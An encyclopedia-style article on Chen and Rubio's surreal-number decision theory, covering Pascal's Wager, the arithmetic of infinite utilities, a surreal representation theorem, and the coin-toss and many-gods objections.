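# Surreal Decisions: Pascal's Wager with Surreal-Number Payoffs

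## Pascal's Wager and the problem with ordinary infinity

Pascal's Wager is an argument that a person ought to believe in God, or at least take steps towards believing, because this is the best bet. It comes from the *Pensées*, the unfinished notes of the seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal. The argument compares what a person stands to gain and lose, rather than offering evidence that God exists, and it depends on salvation having infinite value. Philosophers dispute whether a theory of rational choice can handle such a value. In *Surreal Decisions* (2020), Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio argue that it can if it replaces the usual symbol ∞ with John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that obey ordinary arithmetic.

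### Expected utility and the Wager

The theory in question is expected utility theory. A utility is a number that measures how much a person values an outcome, and a credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. To find the expected utility of an option, one takes each state the world might be in, multiplies the utility the option yields there by the credence in that state, and adds the results:

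EU(A) = Cr(s₁) × u(A, s₁) + … + Cr(sₙ) × u(A, sₙ)

Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values dollars at face value, the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so one should take the bet.

A simpler test is dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If all utilities are finite and every state has positive probability, the dominant option has the higher expected utility.

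Pascal's text runs several arguments together. The one that usually carries the name has three premises, as Alan Hájek reconstructs it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*:

1. The payoffs are those in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.
2. Rationality requires a positive credence in God's existence.
3. Rationality requires one to choose the option with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

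| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, takes "wagering for God" to mean adopting, until death, the practices and way of life that foster belief, rather than performing a momentary act of will. Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect, which favours a finite f₂ over the −∞ that some commentators would enter for the unbeliever whom God condemns.

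Let p be the credence in God's existence. Then:

EU(wager for God) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

EU(wager against God) = p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite

Wagering for God is the better choice for every positive p. A finite prize would not have this effect. Suppose salvation were worth 1,000 units, a devout life were worth −10 units if there is no God, and wagering against God were worth 0 either way. Wagering for God would then be better only for people whose credence in God exceeded 10/1,010, or just under one per cent. If salvation is worth ∞, there is no such threshold, and the argument fails only for people whose credence is exactly zero, on the usual convention that ∞ × 0 = 0.

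### What ∞ does to a sum

The calculation takes place in the extended real numbers, which are the ordinary real numbers together with two further elements, ∞ and −∞. Two rules matter here:

∞ + r = ∞, for every real number r

∞ × r = ∞, for every positive real number r

Adding a finite number to ∞, or multiplying ∞ by a positive real number, leaves it unchanged. This property is called absorption, and Hájek calls its two halves reflexivity under addition and reflexivity under multiplication. Pascal explicitly accepted the first ("Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it"). On Hájek's reading, he had a theological motive, since salvation is supposed to be the best thing possible, so nothing should be able to improve on it. Reflexivity under multiplication makes the size of p irrelevant. It also makes a one-in-a-million chance of salvation worth exactly as much as certain salvation, which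 leads to the objection that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering.

In the slides for their 2015 talk *Great Expectations*, Chen and Rubio illustrate the problem with ordinary infinity using six coin flips that have nothing to do with religion.

| Gamble | Chance of heads | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity or Nothing | 0.5 | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |
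| Infinity or Something | 0.5 | ∞ | 10,000 | ∞ |
| Infinity or Bust | 0.5 | ∞ | −10,000 | ∞ |
| Fair Infinity | 0.5 | ∞ | −∞ | undefined |
| Biased Positive Infinity | 0.9 | ∞ | −∞ | undefined |
| Biased Negative Infinity | 0.1 | ∞ | −∞ | undefined |

Infinity or Something pays ∞ on heads and 10,000 on tails, so its expected utility is 0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × 10,000 = ∞ + 5,000 = ∞. Infinity or Nothing, which pays nothing on tails, and Infinity or Bust, which loses 10,000 on tails, also have an expected utility of ∞. Because the three gambles pay the same on heads and differ only on tails, dominance ranks Infinity or Something first, Infinity or Nothing second and Infinity or Bust last. Expected utility treats them as equal, so a person who followed it would have no reason to refuse to swap the best for the worst.

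Gambles that set ∞ against −∞ pose a worse problem, because they have no expected utility at all. Absorption turns 0.9 × ∞ − 0.1 × ∞ into ∞ − ∞, and no value for that expression is consistent with the other rules. If ∞ − ∞ were 0, for instance, one could subtract ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ and obtain 1 = 0. So the theory cannot rank a ninety per cent chance of bliss with a ten per cent chance of torment above the reverse, though almost everyone would readily choose the first. The same problem arises for anyone who gives positive real credence to both an infinite reward and an infinite punishment for the same act.

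Keeping ∞ and using dominance to break ties would resolve only some of these cases. It would put the three gambles with finite consolation prizes in the right order, but it could not rank the biased coins, which offer identical payoffs at different odds. Either coin might land tails while the other lands heads, so neither flip dominates.

### Cardinals and ordinals

The natural first alternatives to ∞ are the more discriminating infinities that mathematicians have had since Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century. Cantor's cardinal numbers measure the sizes of sets, and the smallest infinite cardinal, ℵ₀, is the size of the set of natural numbers. But cardinals absorb as well. When at least one of two cardinals is infinite, their sum is the larger of the two, so ℵ₀ + 5,000 = ℵ₀ and the ties return. Subtraction also fails, because ℵ₀ − ℵ₀ has no single answer. Removing the even numbers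 from the natural numbers leaves infinitely many, while removing every number above 5 leaves only a handful, even though both take ℵ₀ things away from ℵ₀ things.

Ordinal numbers measure positions in a sequence, and the first infinite ordinal, ω, is the position that comes after all the finite ones. Ordinal addition depends on the order of the terms. The next position after ω is ω + 1, which is larger than ω, but 1 + ω = ω, because putting one extra item in front of an endless queue leaves a queue of the same shape. Chen and Rubio list the ordinals as free of absorption, which is true only when the finite number comes second. This is a serious defect for decision theory because an expected utility is a sum over states, and nothing about a coin settles whether heads or tails should come first in the sum. The value of a consolation prize would therefore depend on the order in which the gamble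 was written down. The ordinals also lack subtraction. No ordinal comes immediately before ω, so there is no ω − 1, and there are no negative ordinals to represent infinite losses.

Both systems also lack the fraction ½. A half chance of ℵ₀ or ω has a defined value only if half of that payoff is a number.

Because of these failures, Chen and Rubio require a number system that contains all the real numbers and all the ordinals in a single ordering. Addition and multiplication must not depend on the order of the numbers and must not absorb. Every number must have a negative, and every number except zero must have a reciprocal. The surreal numbers meet these requirements.

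### The continuity axiom

Better arithmetic is not enough by itself, because decision theorists derive utilities from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave decision theory its modern form in the 1940s, proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of axioms, including one called continuity, then there are real-valued utilities such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This theorem is a large part of the case for premise 3 of the Wager.

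Suppose someone prefers C to B and B to A. Continuity requires that, for some real-valued probability p, a gamble that yields C with probability p and A otherwise is exactly as good as B. Let A be nothing, B one dollar and C a hundred dollars, with each dollar worth the same as the last. The gamble is then as good as B when p is one in a hundred. If C is a million dollars, p is one in a million. The required probability shrinks as C gets better, but it exists for any finite C.

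Now let C be salvation. Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that controls the probability of getting C instead of A. At every setting above zero, however low, the gamble on salvation is better than the dollar. At zero the gamble is worth nothing, so the dollar is better. The preference switches without any setting at which the two are equal. Hájek concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* that premise 1 is in tension with premise 3, since the infinite payoff violates an axiom of the theory that requires maximizing expected utility.

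It is less clear which assumption to give up. A person who would trade any sum of money for any real chance of heaven can rank all the options without cycles, and if such a ranking is irrational, continuity seems to be the only axiom it violates. Hájek has argued that rationality does not require continuity. Chen and Rubio instead keep the form of the axiom and add probabilities that are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

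### Banning infinite utilities or repairing them

Decision theorists can respond to these problems by finding better mathematics for infinite utilities or by excluding such utilities from the theory. Richard Jeffrey, one of the main architects of the theory in its Bayesian form, held that Pascal's Wager lies outside its scope, and both he and Edward McClennen found the notion of infinite utility suspect. Another objection is that a finite creature might only be able to appreciate an infinite reward finitely. Excluding infinite utilities may weaken the Wager less than it seems, however. Hájek points out that only finitely many people will ever live, so among those with a positive real credence in God there is a smallest credence, and some finite reward is large enough to make wagering the better choice even at that credence. In the example above, raising the value of salvation from 1,000 to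 ten billion lowers the threshold from about one per cent to about one in a billion.

Banning infinite prizes does not rule out infinite expected utilities. In the St. Petersburg game, one tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this happens on toss n, the prize is 2ⁿ units of utility. Every prize is finite, but each possible length of the game contributes (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite total. Excluding this case too requires a stronger restriction, such as a limit on how good any outcome can be. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, observes that theorists who want to eliminate infinities often end up changing their account of finite cases in this way, by bounding utility or discounting the future. That is a serious drawback if the finite theory was already sound.

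The case for better mathematics begins with people's preferences about infinite payoffs, which are often clear. Nobody needs a theory to prefer Infinity or Something to Infinity or Bust, or, in an example that Hájek and Jackson take from Jackson and Rogers, a 0.9 chance of an infinite good to a 0.1 chance of it. If these preferences make sense but the calculation cannot reproduce them, the problem may be the symbol ∞. In their slides, Chen and Rubio call it "(infinitely) vague". It stands for every infinite magnitude, so it cannot represent differences between them.

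Others have taken similar approaches. Hájek showed in 2003 that the Wager becomes valid if salvation has a surreal utility, though he doubted that Pascal could accept a reward that one more unit of utility would improve. In *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, Herzberg proved a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for the hyperreal numbers, another system with infinite and infinitesimal members. Ord's recent work also uses hyperreals.

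### Where the theory came from

Chen and Rubio were both in the philosophy department at Rutgers University when they worked out the idea. Chen is now an associate professor of philosophy and data science at UC San Diego and works mainly on the foundations of physics. Rubio is an assistant professor at Toronto Metropolitan University and works on decision theory, metaphysics and the philosophy of religion. Chen said in a 3:16 interview, *The Wentaculus, Time's Arrow, Laws and Vagueness*, that the project followed a suggestion from Hájek.

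The slides with the six gambles come from a talk at Peking University on 22 December 2015. It was the last of five presentations that year, according to Chen's *Curriculum Vitae*, and a short version had already appeared in a conference volume. The talk covered more than the eventual paper, and much of it concerned the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game in which gains and losses alternate. Its expected payoffs form the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which adds up to the natural logarithm of 2 in that order but can be rearranged to add up to any other number. Surreal payoffs do not automatically solve the problems raised by such infinite sums, and in 2022 Chen still listed a joint paper on them as in preparation.

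*Surreal Decisions*, which appeared online in June 2018 and in print in 2020, keeps to infinite payoffs and takes the Wager as its test case. Chen and Rubio set out to prove a representation theorem with surreal numbers in place of real ones, and to show that the resulting theory agrees with dominance where the theory using ∞ did not. They then apply it to the objections from mixed strategies and from rival gods. They conclude that the Wager is mathematically coherent but is not the argument Pascal wanted, one that supports religious commitment whatever one's credences. What a person should do still depends on how probable they find theism and its rivals.

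## Surreal numbers as utilities and probabilities

*Surreal Decisions* uses surreal numbers for both the utilities and the credences in the expected utility formula. John Conway arrived at these numbers through research on endgames in the board game Go and set them out in his 1976 book *On Numbers and Games*. They include the real numbers, the ordinals, and numbers such as ω − 1, √ω and 1/ω.

### Building the numbers

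Conway builds each surreal number from two sets of numbers already built. If L and R are such sets, and every member of L is less than every member of R, then {L|R} is the simplest number greater than every member of L and less than every member of R. Here "simplest" means that the construction reaches it before any other number between L and R.

The process can start from nothing because both sets may be empty, which gives 0 = {|}. With 0 available, one can form 1 = {0|} and −1 = {|0}. The next round adds 2 = {1|}, ½ = {0|1} and their negatives. Any finite number of rounds yields only whole numbers and fractions whose denominators are powers of two. After all the finite rounds, however, L and R can be infinite sets. The remaining real numbers then begin to appear, along with infinite and infinitesimal ones:

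- ω = {0, 1, 2, 3, … |}, the simplest number greater than every natural number
- 1/ω = {0 | 1, ½, ¼, …}, the simplest positive number smaller than all these fractions
- ω − 1 = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω}, the simplest number that is greater than every natural number but less than ω
- √ω = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω, ω/2, ω/4, …}, which is infinite but smaller than any real fraction of ω

Addition is defined similarly. The sum x + y is the simplest number that is greater than every sum obtained by replacing x or y with a member of its left set, and less than every sum obtained by replacing x or y with a member of its right set. For ω + 1, replacing ω with a natural number n gives n + 1, and replacing 1 with 0 gives ω. The right sets of ω and 1 are empty, so ω + 1 = {1, 2, 3, …, ω |}, which is greater than ω. Adding in the other order produces the same sets, so 1 + ω equals ω + 1, unlike in ordinal arithmetic.

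To negate a surreal number, one negates every member of its two sets and swaps the sets. Costin and Ehrlich (2022) state this rule correctly in *Integration on the Surreals*. A misprint in *Surreal Decisions* omits the swap, which would make −1 equal to {0|}, or 1. The paper's later arguments do not depend on the misprint.

### Arithmetic without absorption

The surreals form an ordered field, so they have the negatives, reciprocals and laws of arithmetic that Chen and Rubio required. It also follows that any two surreals can be compared, and that adding the same number to both sides of an inequality, or multiplying both sides by a positive number, preserves the inequality.

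These properties rule out absorption. If x + r = x, subtracting x from both sides gives r = 0. If x × r = x and x is not 0, dividing both sides by x gives r = 1. So adding anything other than 0 changes an infinite number, and so does multiplying it by anything other than 1.

Chen and Rubio can therefore put ω in place of ∞ in the six coin flips that caused trouble for the ordinary theory:

| Gamble | Expected utility |
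|---|---|
| Biased Positive Infinity | 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω |
| Infinity or Something | 0.5ω + 5,000 |
| Infinity or Nothing | 0.5ω |
| Infinity or Bust | 0.5ω − 5,000 |
| Fair Infinity | 0.5ω − 0.5ω = 0 |
| Biased Negative Infinity | 0.1ω − 0.9ω = −0.8ω |

The order agrees with dominance where dominance applies, and it also ranks the biased coins. However, it depends on using the same ω throughout. If the reward were ω and the punishment −ω², the coin with a 90 per cent chance of the reward would have an expected utility of 0.9ω − 0.1ω², which is negative and infinite. The calculation therefore requires settling the relative size of the two payoffs.

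### The representation theorem

The calculation shows that surreal utilities behave well. To show that a rational person's preferences can be described by such utilities, Chen and Rubio prove a surreal version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and the probabilities may be any surreal numbers from 0 to 1. The theorem states that a surreal utility function represents a person's preferences, with each lottery's utility equal to its expected utility, if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms:

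1. **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. **Transitivity.** If z is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as x.
3. **Continuity\*.** If y ranks between x and z, then for some surreal probability p, a gamble that yields x with probability p and z otherwise is exactly as good as y.
4. **Independence\*.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same surreal proportions, does not change which of the two is better, as long as the original lotteries keep some positive weight.

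The theorem in *Surreal Decisions* is about "a finite space of lotteries". This must mean lotteries over finitely many outcomes, because mixing even two lotteries in different proportions produces infinitely many others.

The proof starts with the best outcome, b, and the worst, w. Both exist because there are finitely many outcomes, and Independence\* ensures that no lottery is better than b or worse than w. If b and w are equally good, then all lotteries are equally good and can have utility 0. Otherwise, by Independence\*, a gamble that yields b with probability p and w with probability 1 − p gets better as p increases.

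For any lottery x, Continuity\* gives a value of p at which the gamble between b and w is exactly as good as x. This value is unique, since a higher p would make the gamble better than x and a lower p would make it worse. The proof defines U(x) as this p. A better lottery matches a gamble with a higher p, so U ranks the lotteries correctly.

The last step is to show that the utility of a mixture is its expected utility. Suppose a lottery yields x with probability r and y otherwise. Independence\* lets us replace x and y with the gambles that match them. The resulting gamble yields b with total probability r × U(x) + (1 − r) × U(y), so this is the utility of the mixture.

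Conversely, suppose the utilities exist. Continuity\* is the only axiom that isn't trivial to verify. If U(x) < U(y) < U(z), the gamble between x and z that has the same utility as y gives z a probability of (U(y) − U(x)) / (U(z) − U(x)), which exists because surreal numbers can be divided.

### What "infinite" means here

All the utilities that the proof constructs lie between 0 and 1, so none is infinite. Suppose someone can receive nothing, a dollar or salvation. Receiving nothing has utility 0 and salvation has utility 1. The dollar's utility is the chance of salvation that is exactly as good as a dollar, and for a Pascalian this chance must be infinitesimal, say 1/ω. Multiplying all three utilities by ω gives the more familiar 0, 1 and ω without changing any preference.

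"Infinite" here describes a ratio between goods. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, define this ratio without using infinite numbers. Relative to staying at home, a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park if, for every whole number n, a 1/n chance of going to the aquarium, and otherwise staying at home, is better than going to the park.

### Does the theorem need the surreals?

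The proof uses only the properties of an ordered field, so it would work in any other ordered field that supplied both the probabilities and the utilities. With the real numbers, it yields a version of the classical theorem, and it would also work with the hyperreals. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the surreals to either of these fields.

A better reason is the size of the surreals. As Chen and Rubio note in their 2015 slides, Conway proved that the surreals contain a copy of every ordered field, so a theory that uses them never has to enlarge its number system to fit a new magnitude of value. Their size also makes the Completeness axiom very demanding, because it requires a preference between any two gambles that the surreals generate, and there are too many surreals to form a set.

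Frederik Herzberg's 2011 paper *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* instead obtains its theorem by applying a transfer principle to the classical theorem. Under this principle, statements of a certain logical form that are true of the real numbers are also true of the hyperreals. The resulting continuity axiom is weaker than Continuity\*. If y ranks between x and z, the axiom requires only that some gamble between x and z is worse than y and that another is better. Herzberg added that it was "unclear" how to obtain a surreal version.

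Chen and Rubio's 2015 slides stated a surreal theorem with this weaker axiom. A counterexample, which is not theirs, shows why the published theorem needs the stronger axiom. Let A be nothing, C salvation, and B something in between. Suppose a person thinks B is better than every infinitesimal chance of C but worse than every larger chance. Some gambles between A and C are worse than B and others are better, as the weaker axiom requires. Treating B's utility as an extra quantity between the infinitesimals and the larger numbers extends these preferences to all mixtures of the three outcomes without violating any of the 2015 axioms.

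But no surreal number can be B's utility. Suppose A has utility 0, B has utility u and C has utility 1. If u is infinitesimal, then so is 2u, and a 2u chance of C would be better than B. If u is larger than every infinitesimal, then so is u/2, and a u/2 chance of C would be worse than B. Either result contradicts the person's preferences.

Herzberg's theorem avoids the problem because it covers only "internal" preferences, roughly those definable in the language to which the transfer principle applies. That language cannot separate the infinitesimals from the other hyperreals, so the theorem does not cover the preferences in the example. Chen and Rubio have no transfer principle and instead rule out such preferences by assuming in Continuity\* that an exact point of indifference always exists.

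### Surreal credences

Continuity\* makes sense only if probabilities can be infinitesimal. *Surreal Decisions* explains such probabilities with two characters, Rene, who has a lottery ticket, and Blaise, who has a ticket for salvation. Suppose, for illustration, that the lottery prize is worth 1,000 units of utility, salvation is worth ω, and each character regards their ticket as exactly as good as one unit for certain. Rene's credence in winning is then 1/1,000. Blaise's must be 1/ω, because no real-valued credence would give the ticket for salvation a finite positive value.

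A person can have preferences about such tickets without having an infinitesimal credence in God. Herzberg makes this point about the hyperreal theory, in which a person must be able to compare gambles with infinitesimal chances but can still give God's existence an ordinary real probability. The distinction matters for the Wager because, with a credence of 1/ω in God, a payoff of ω would have an expected value of only 1.

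Surreal credences keep most of the standard rules of probability. No credence is negative, the credences in all the possible states add up to 1, and the credence that one of several incompatible events will happen is the sum of the credences in each. The standard theory also applies this last rule to infinitely many events, which is called countable additivity. Surreal credences cannot in general satisfy it. In a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, for example, each ticket might have a 1/ω chance. Any finite number of tickets then has only an infinitesimal chance of including the winner, such as 1,000/ω for a thousand tickets, and there is no standard way to add up the chances of all the tickets. Chen and Rubio need only finite additivity, since an expected utility over finitely many states is a finite sum.

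### Is heaven worth ω or √ω?

The theory does not determine how large an infinite payoff should be. Chen and Rubio reply that only preferences matter, since utilities exist to represent them. If a dollar has utility 1, someone who values a dollar as much as a 1/ω chance of heaven assigns heaven utility ω, and someone who values it as much as a 1/√ω chance assigns heaven utility √ω. Herzberg similarly compares choosing an infinite hyperreal value to choosing a scale for ordinary utilities.

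Scaling does not fully answer the question. If getting nothing is worth 0 and a dollar is worth 1, the scale is already fixed, and moving heaven from ω to √ω changes the person's preferences, though only among gambles with infinitesimal chances. When the probabilities are real-valued, both values rank gambles among nothing, a dollar and heaven in the same way, first by the chance of heaven and then by the chance of a dollar. Choosing between the two values therefore requires preferences about chances that no coin or lottery could supply, and it is doubtful that anyone has such preferences.

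### Infinitely many states

The theorem covers lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Extending it to infinitely many is hard because the usual definition of an infinite sum fails in the surreals, even for sums that converge in the reals. In the real numbers, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … equals 1 because 1 is the smallest number that the running totals never exceed. In the surreals, the totals also never exceed 1 − 1/ω or 1 − 2/ω, and there is no smallest number that they never exceed. This is because, whenever b is greater than every member of a set S, the number {S|b} is also greater than every member of S but less than b.

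The St. Petersburg game, whose possible lengths each contribute 1 to the expected utility, is harder still. The running totals 1, 2, 3, … stay below ω, ω − 1, ω/2 and √ω, so they don't determine a single value. Choosing ω because it is the simplest brings back absorption, since removing the first term from 1 + 1 + 1 + … leaves the same series, whose value would still be ω when it ought to be ω − 1.

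Some infinite sums of surreals have agreed values. As Costin and Ehrlich explain, Conway's definition of convergence covers any series in powers of 1/ω with real coefficients, such as 1 + 1/ω + 1/ω² + …, where each term is infinitely smaller than the one before. The terms of the St. Petersburg series never shrink, so this definition does not apply to it.

In their 2015 slides, Chen and Rubio suggested four ideas for games with infinitely many states. One was to allow only certain orders of summation. Without this restriction, regrouping the terms of the series (1 − ω) + (ω − ω²) + (ω² − ω³) + … seems to give a sum of 1, although every term is negative. The other ideas were to privilege one of the equivalent utility scales, to make a surreal version of a theory that compares gambles state by state, and to define sums for series of an exact infinite length. In a footnote to *Surreal Decisions*,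 they said they hoped to write a second paper on infinite sums, but it does not seem to have appeared.

Russell and Isaacs argue that no number system can give the St. Petersburg game a utility, and they name Chen and Rubio's theory as one their argument affects. They imagine Lin, who values each dollar equally. For any n, a version of the game that stops after n tosses is worth n dollars to Lin, and the full game is better than that, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But the game is certain to pay a finite sum, so anything Lin values above every finite sum, such as true love, is certain to be better than whatever the game pays. The game is therefore worth more than every finite prize but less than every infinite one, and no possible prize is worth exactly as much as the game. Assigning the game ω, √ω or any other utility would imply that some prize could be worth exactly as much.

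Lin's preferences also lead to bad choices. Suppose Lin has a St. Petersburg ticket, and a stranger offers Lin $100 and a ticket to a separate game with the same rules in exchange for it. Lin pays $50 to travel to the stranger's house, but learns on arrival that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Since Lin's own ticket is still worth more than any finite sum, Lin keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. Lin would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid.

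Russell and Isaacs show that preferences avoid such trouble if they satisfy Countable Independence, which extends the usual independence axiom to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. The axiom still allows infinite utilities. In one of their examples, Maggie thinks the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, so she compares gambles by their chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park to break ties. In surreal terms, a gamble with a chance q of the aquarium and p of the park is worth qω + p. Countable Independence does forbid an infinite sequence of goods, each at least twice as good as the last. The surreals contain many such sequences, including 1, ω, ω², and so on, so a surreal theory that included the axiom would have to limit which utilities one person could assign.

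Russell and Isaacs are not certain that rationality requires the axiom. Suppose Methuselah would give up a dollar for any positive real probability of extending his life, however small, provided the extension is long enough. His preferences violate the axiom, but Russell and Isaacs see nothing obviously wrong with them.

### Hyperreal sums and surreal integrals

Ord's method assigns a value to the St. Petersburg game using hyperreal numbers. A hyperreal number corresponds to an infinite sequence of real numbers, and Ord writes ω for the hyperreal corresponding to 1, 2, 3, …. The value of an infinite sum is the hyperreal corresponding to its sequence of running totals. So 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω, 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω − 1. Changing a single term changes the total, as it would in a finite sum.

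For the St. Petersburg game, Ord adds up the contributions by size of prize. The prizes are the powers of two, so the running total for prizes up to N is log₂ N, rounded down. The game's value is therefore log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any positive real fraction of ω. By the same method, doubling every prize gives twice that value minus 2, instead of exactly twice. Ord acknowledges that the method handles doubling badly and suggests adding up the contributions by probability instead.

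The method also depends on an ultrafilter, a rule that determines which sets of positions count as "large" when two sequences disagree at some positions. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is positive and infinite under some ultrafilters and negative and infinite under others. Ord treats a claim about a sum as settled only if it holds under every ultrafilter.

In response to Russell and Isaacs, Ord's best guess is that infinite cases require giving up the principle that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible prizes. Ord also concedes having no principled reason to measure infinite values by this particular hyperreal. He suggests that the surreals might do better because their ω has a more special place in the system, but leaves a surreal version to further work.

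Such a version would need a theory of surreal integration, since integrals replace sums when the possible states form a continuum. Simon Norton proposed a definition, but it had fundamental flaws. For example, the answer could depend on how one described a function rather than on its values. Costin and Ehrlich have since defined integrals for a large class of functions, including most that arise in applications. *Contemporary Infinitesimalist Theories of Continua* (2018) gives the example that the integral of eˣ from 0 to ω is e^ω − 1. But Costin and Ehrlich describe the general problem as "largely open", and they show that set theory without the axiom of choice cannot prove that suitable integrals exist for all smooth functions.

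Shnitman (2024), in *Applying numerosity to surreal integration*, proposes a definition of the integral that gives up linearity for infinite factors, so multiplying a function by ω need not multiply its integral by ω. This would be hard to accept in decision theory, where valuing salvation at 1 and a dollar at 1/ω is supposed to differ only in scale from valuing salvation at ω and a dollar at 1. Without linearity, the choice of scale could change which gamble has the higher expected utility.

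## The mixed-strategy and many-gods objections

Someone can accept all three premises of Pascal's Wager and still have no reason to wager for God, because many other acts have the same infinite expected utility as wagering. Antony Duff argued this in *Pascal's Wager and Infinite Utilities* (1986), and Hájek developed the argument in 2003.

### Tossing a coin for salvation

Suppose a person tosses a fair coin, wagers for God if it lands heads, and wagers against God if it lands tails. Letting chance decide in this way is a mixed strategy. If salvation is worth ∞, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × ∞ plus a finite number, which is ∞. The odds make no difference, so the expected utility would still be ∞ if the person wagered for God only when a particular lottery ticket won. Under Premise 3, a person must choose the option with the highest expected utility, but countless options have the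 same expected utility of ∞.

Duff and Hájek go further, arguing that no course of action rules out a person's coming to wager for God. Someone who ignores the Wager and goes out for a hamburger, or even practises devil worship, may still end up a believer. Any positive real chance of this, multiplied by ∞, gives ∞, so every act has the same expected utility. Duff concluded that he had no reason even to try to become more likely to believe. Hájek supports the argument with regularity, the principle that a rational person gives credence 0 only to contradictions. Defenders of the Wager have a motive to accept regularity, because it would also support premise 2.

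Doubting Pascal's premises does not avoid the problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the name "Pascal's Revenge". Someone who sees a one-in-a-million chance that the premises are all true must still multiply that chance by ∞, so every act also has infinite expected value for them.

Bradley Monton replied in 2011 that a person whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss again as they had before. Someone who keeps tossing will, with probability 1, eventually get heads and wager for God. Robertson answered that a person could instead roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die, and so on, wagering only if a die lands on 1. The chance of ever wagering is then only ½. Easwaran and Monton responded by imagining an idealized person who rolls uncountably many times and wagers with probability 1. Hájek's 2003 paper contains a simpler answer to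 Monton, which is that whatever the person does after tails still has infinite expected utility, so nothing requires another toss.

The surreal theory breaks the tie without any appeal to repeated tosses. In the first table of *Surreal Decisions*, a Christian life is worth ∞ if God exists and 10 if not, while a non-Christian life is worth 5 if God exists and 10 if not. With ω in place of ∞ and a credence of 0.01 in God, the expected utilities are:

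Wager for God: 0.01 × ω + 0.99 × 10 = 0.01ω + 9.9

Wager against God: 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.95

Toss a fair coin: 0.5 × (0.01ω + 9.9) + 0.5 × 9.95 = 0.005ω + 9.925

The coin toss has a slightly larger finite part, because it keeps half of the small expected benefit of a non-Christian life if God exists. But wagering outright is better by 0.005ω − 0.025, which is infinite. More generally, a strategy that leads to wagering with probability q is worth 0.01qω + 9.95 − 0.05q, which increases with q, so wagering outright beats every mixed strategy.

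The same formula applies to the hamburger. If going out for one leaves a one-in-a-million chance of later wagering for God, its expected utility is 0.00000001ω plus about 9.95. Hájek noticed that every act still has infinite expected utility on this approach, but the infinities now differ, so practical reasoning is possible again. The reasoning is strange, however, because a restaurant that offers even a slightly higher real chance of conversion than another is the better choice, no matter how bad its food is.

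### Other ways to break the tie

George Schlesinger proposed a simpler solution in 1994. When several options have infinite expected utility, his rule is to choose the one most likely to win the infinite prize. This favours wagering over the coin toss. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc, and Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, agrees that it seems ad hoc unless it is part of a systematic theory of preference. The rule also cannot rank options that offer the same chance of the prize. For example, it does not explain why a coin flip that pays ∞ or 10,000 is better than one that pays ∞ or −10,000.

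Bartha supplies such a theory by replacing utilities with ratios. When utilities are finite, the utility of A relative to B, measured from a baseline Z, is

U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z))

For infinite goods, Bartha defines the ratio through preferences between gambles. If every positive chance of salvation is at least as good as a given earthly outcome, that outcome has a utility of 0 relative to salvation, while salvation has a utility of 1 relative to itself. Graham Oppy works through the coin toss in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*. If the credence in God is p, the relative expected utility is p for wagering outright, p/2 for the coin toss, and 0 for doing neither.

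Bartha's approach needs no infinite numbers beyond ∞, and it gives Schlesinger's rule the foundation it lacked. But because it gives earthly goods zero value relative to salvation, it assigns ½ to both of the coin flips with different consolation prizes, while their surreal utilities differ by 10,000 units.

### Could anything be better than salvation?

Although surreal utilities make the Wager valid, Hájek objects that they cannot represent salvation as the best thing possible, which is how he reads Pascal. He says that salvation, with a utility of ω, "isn't even close" to the best, since ω + 1 is greater than ω, ω² is as far above ω as ω is above 1, and ω³ and higher powers continue without end.

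Hájek turns the mixed-strategy objection into a dilemma for every version of the Wager. If neither adding to the value of salvation nor multiplying it by a probability changes it, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering. If both operations change it, something could be better than salvation. Pascal needs a value that addition leaves unchanged but that shrinks when multiplied by a probability below 1, and Hájek sees no prospect of finding one. However, a footnote in *Surreal Decisions* points to a hyperreal model that has both properties.

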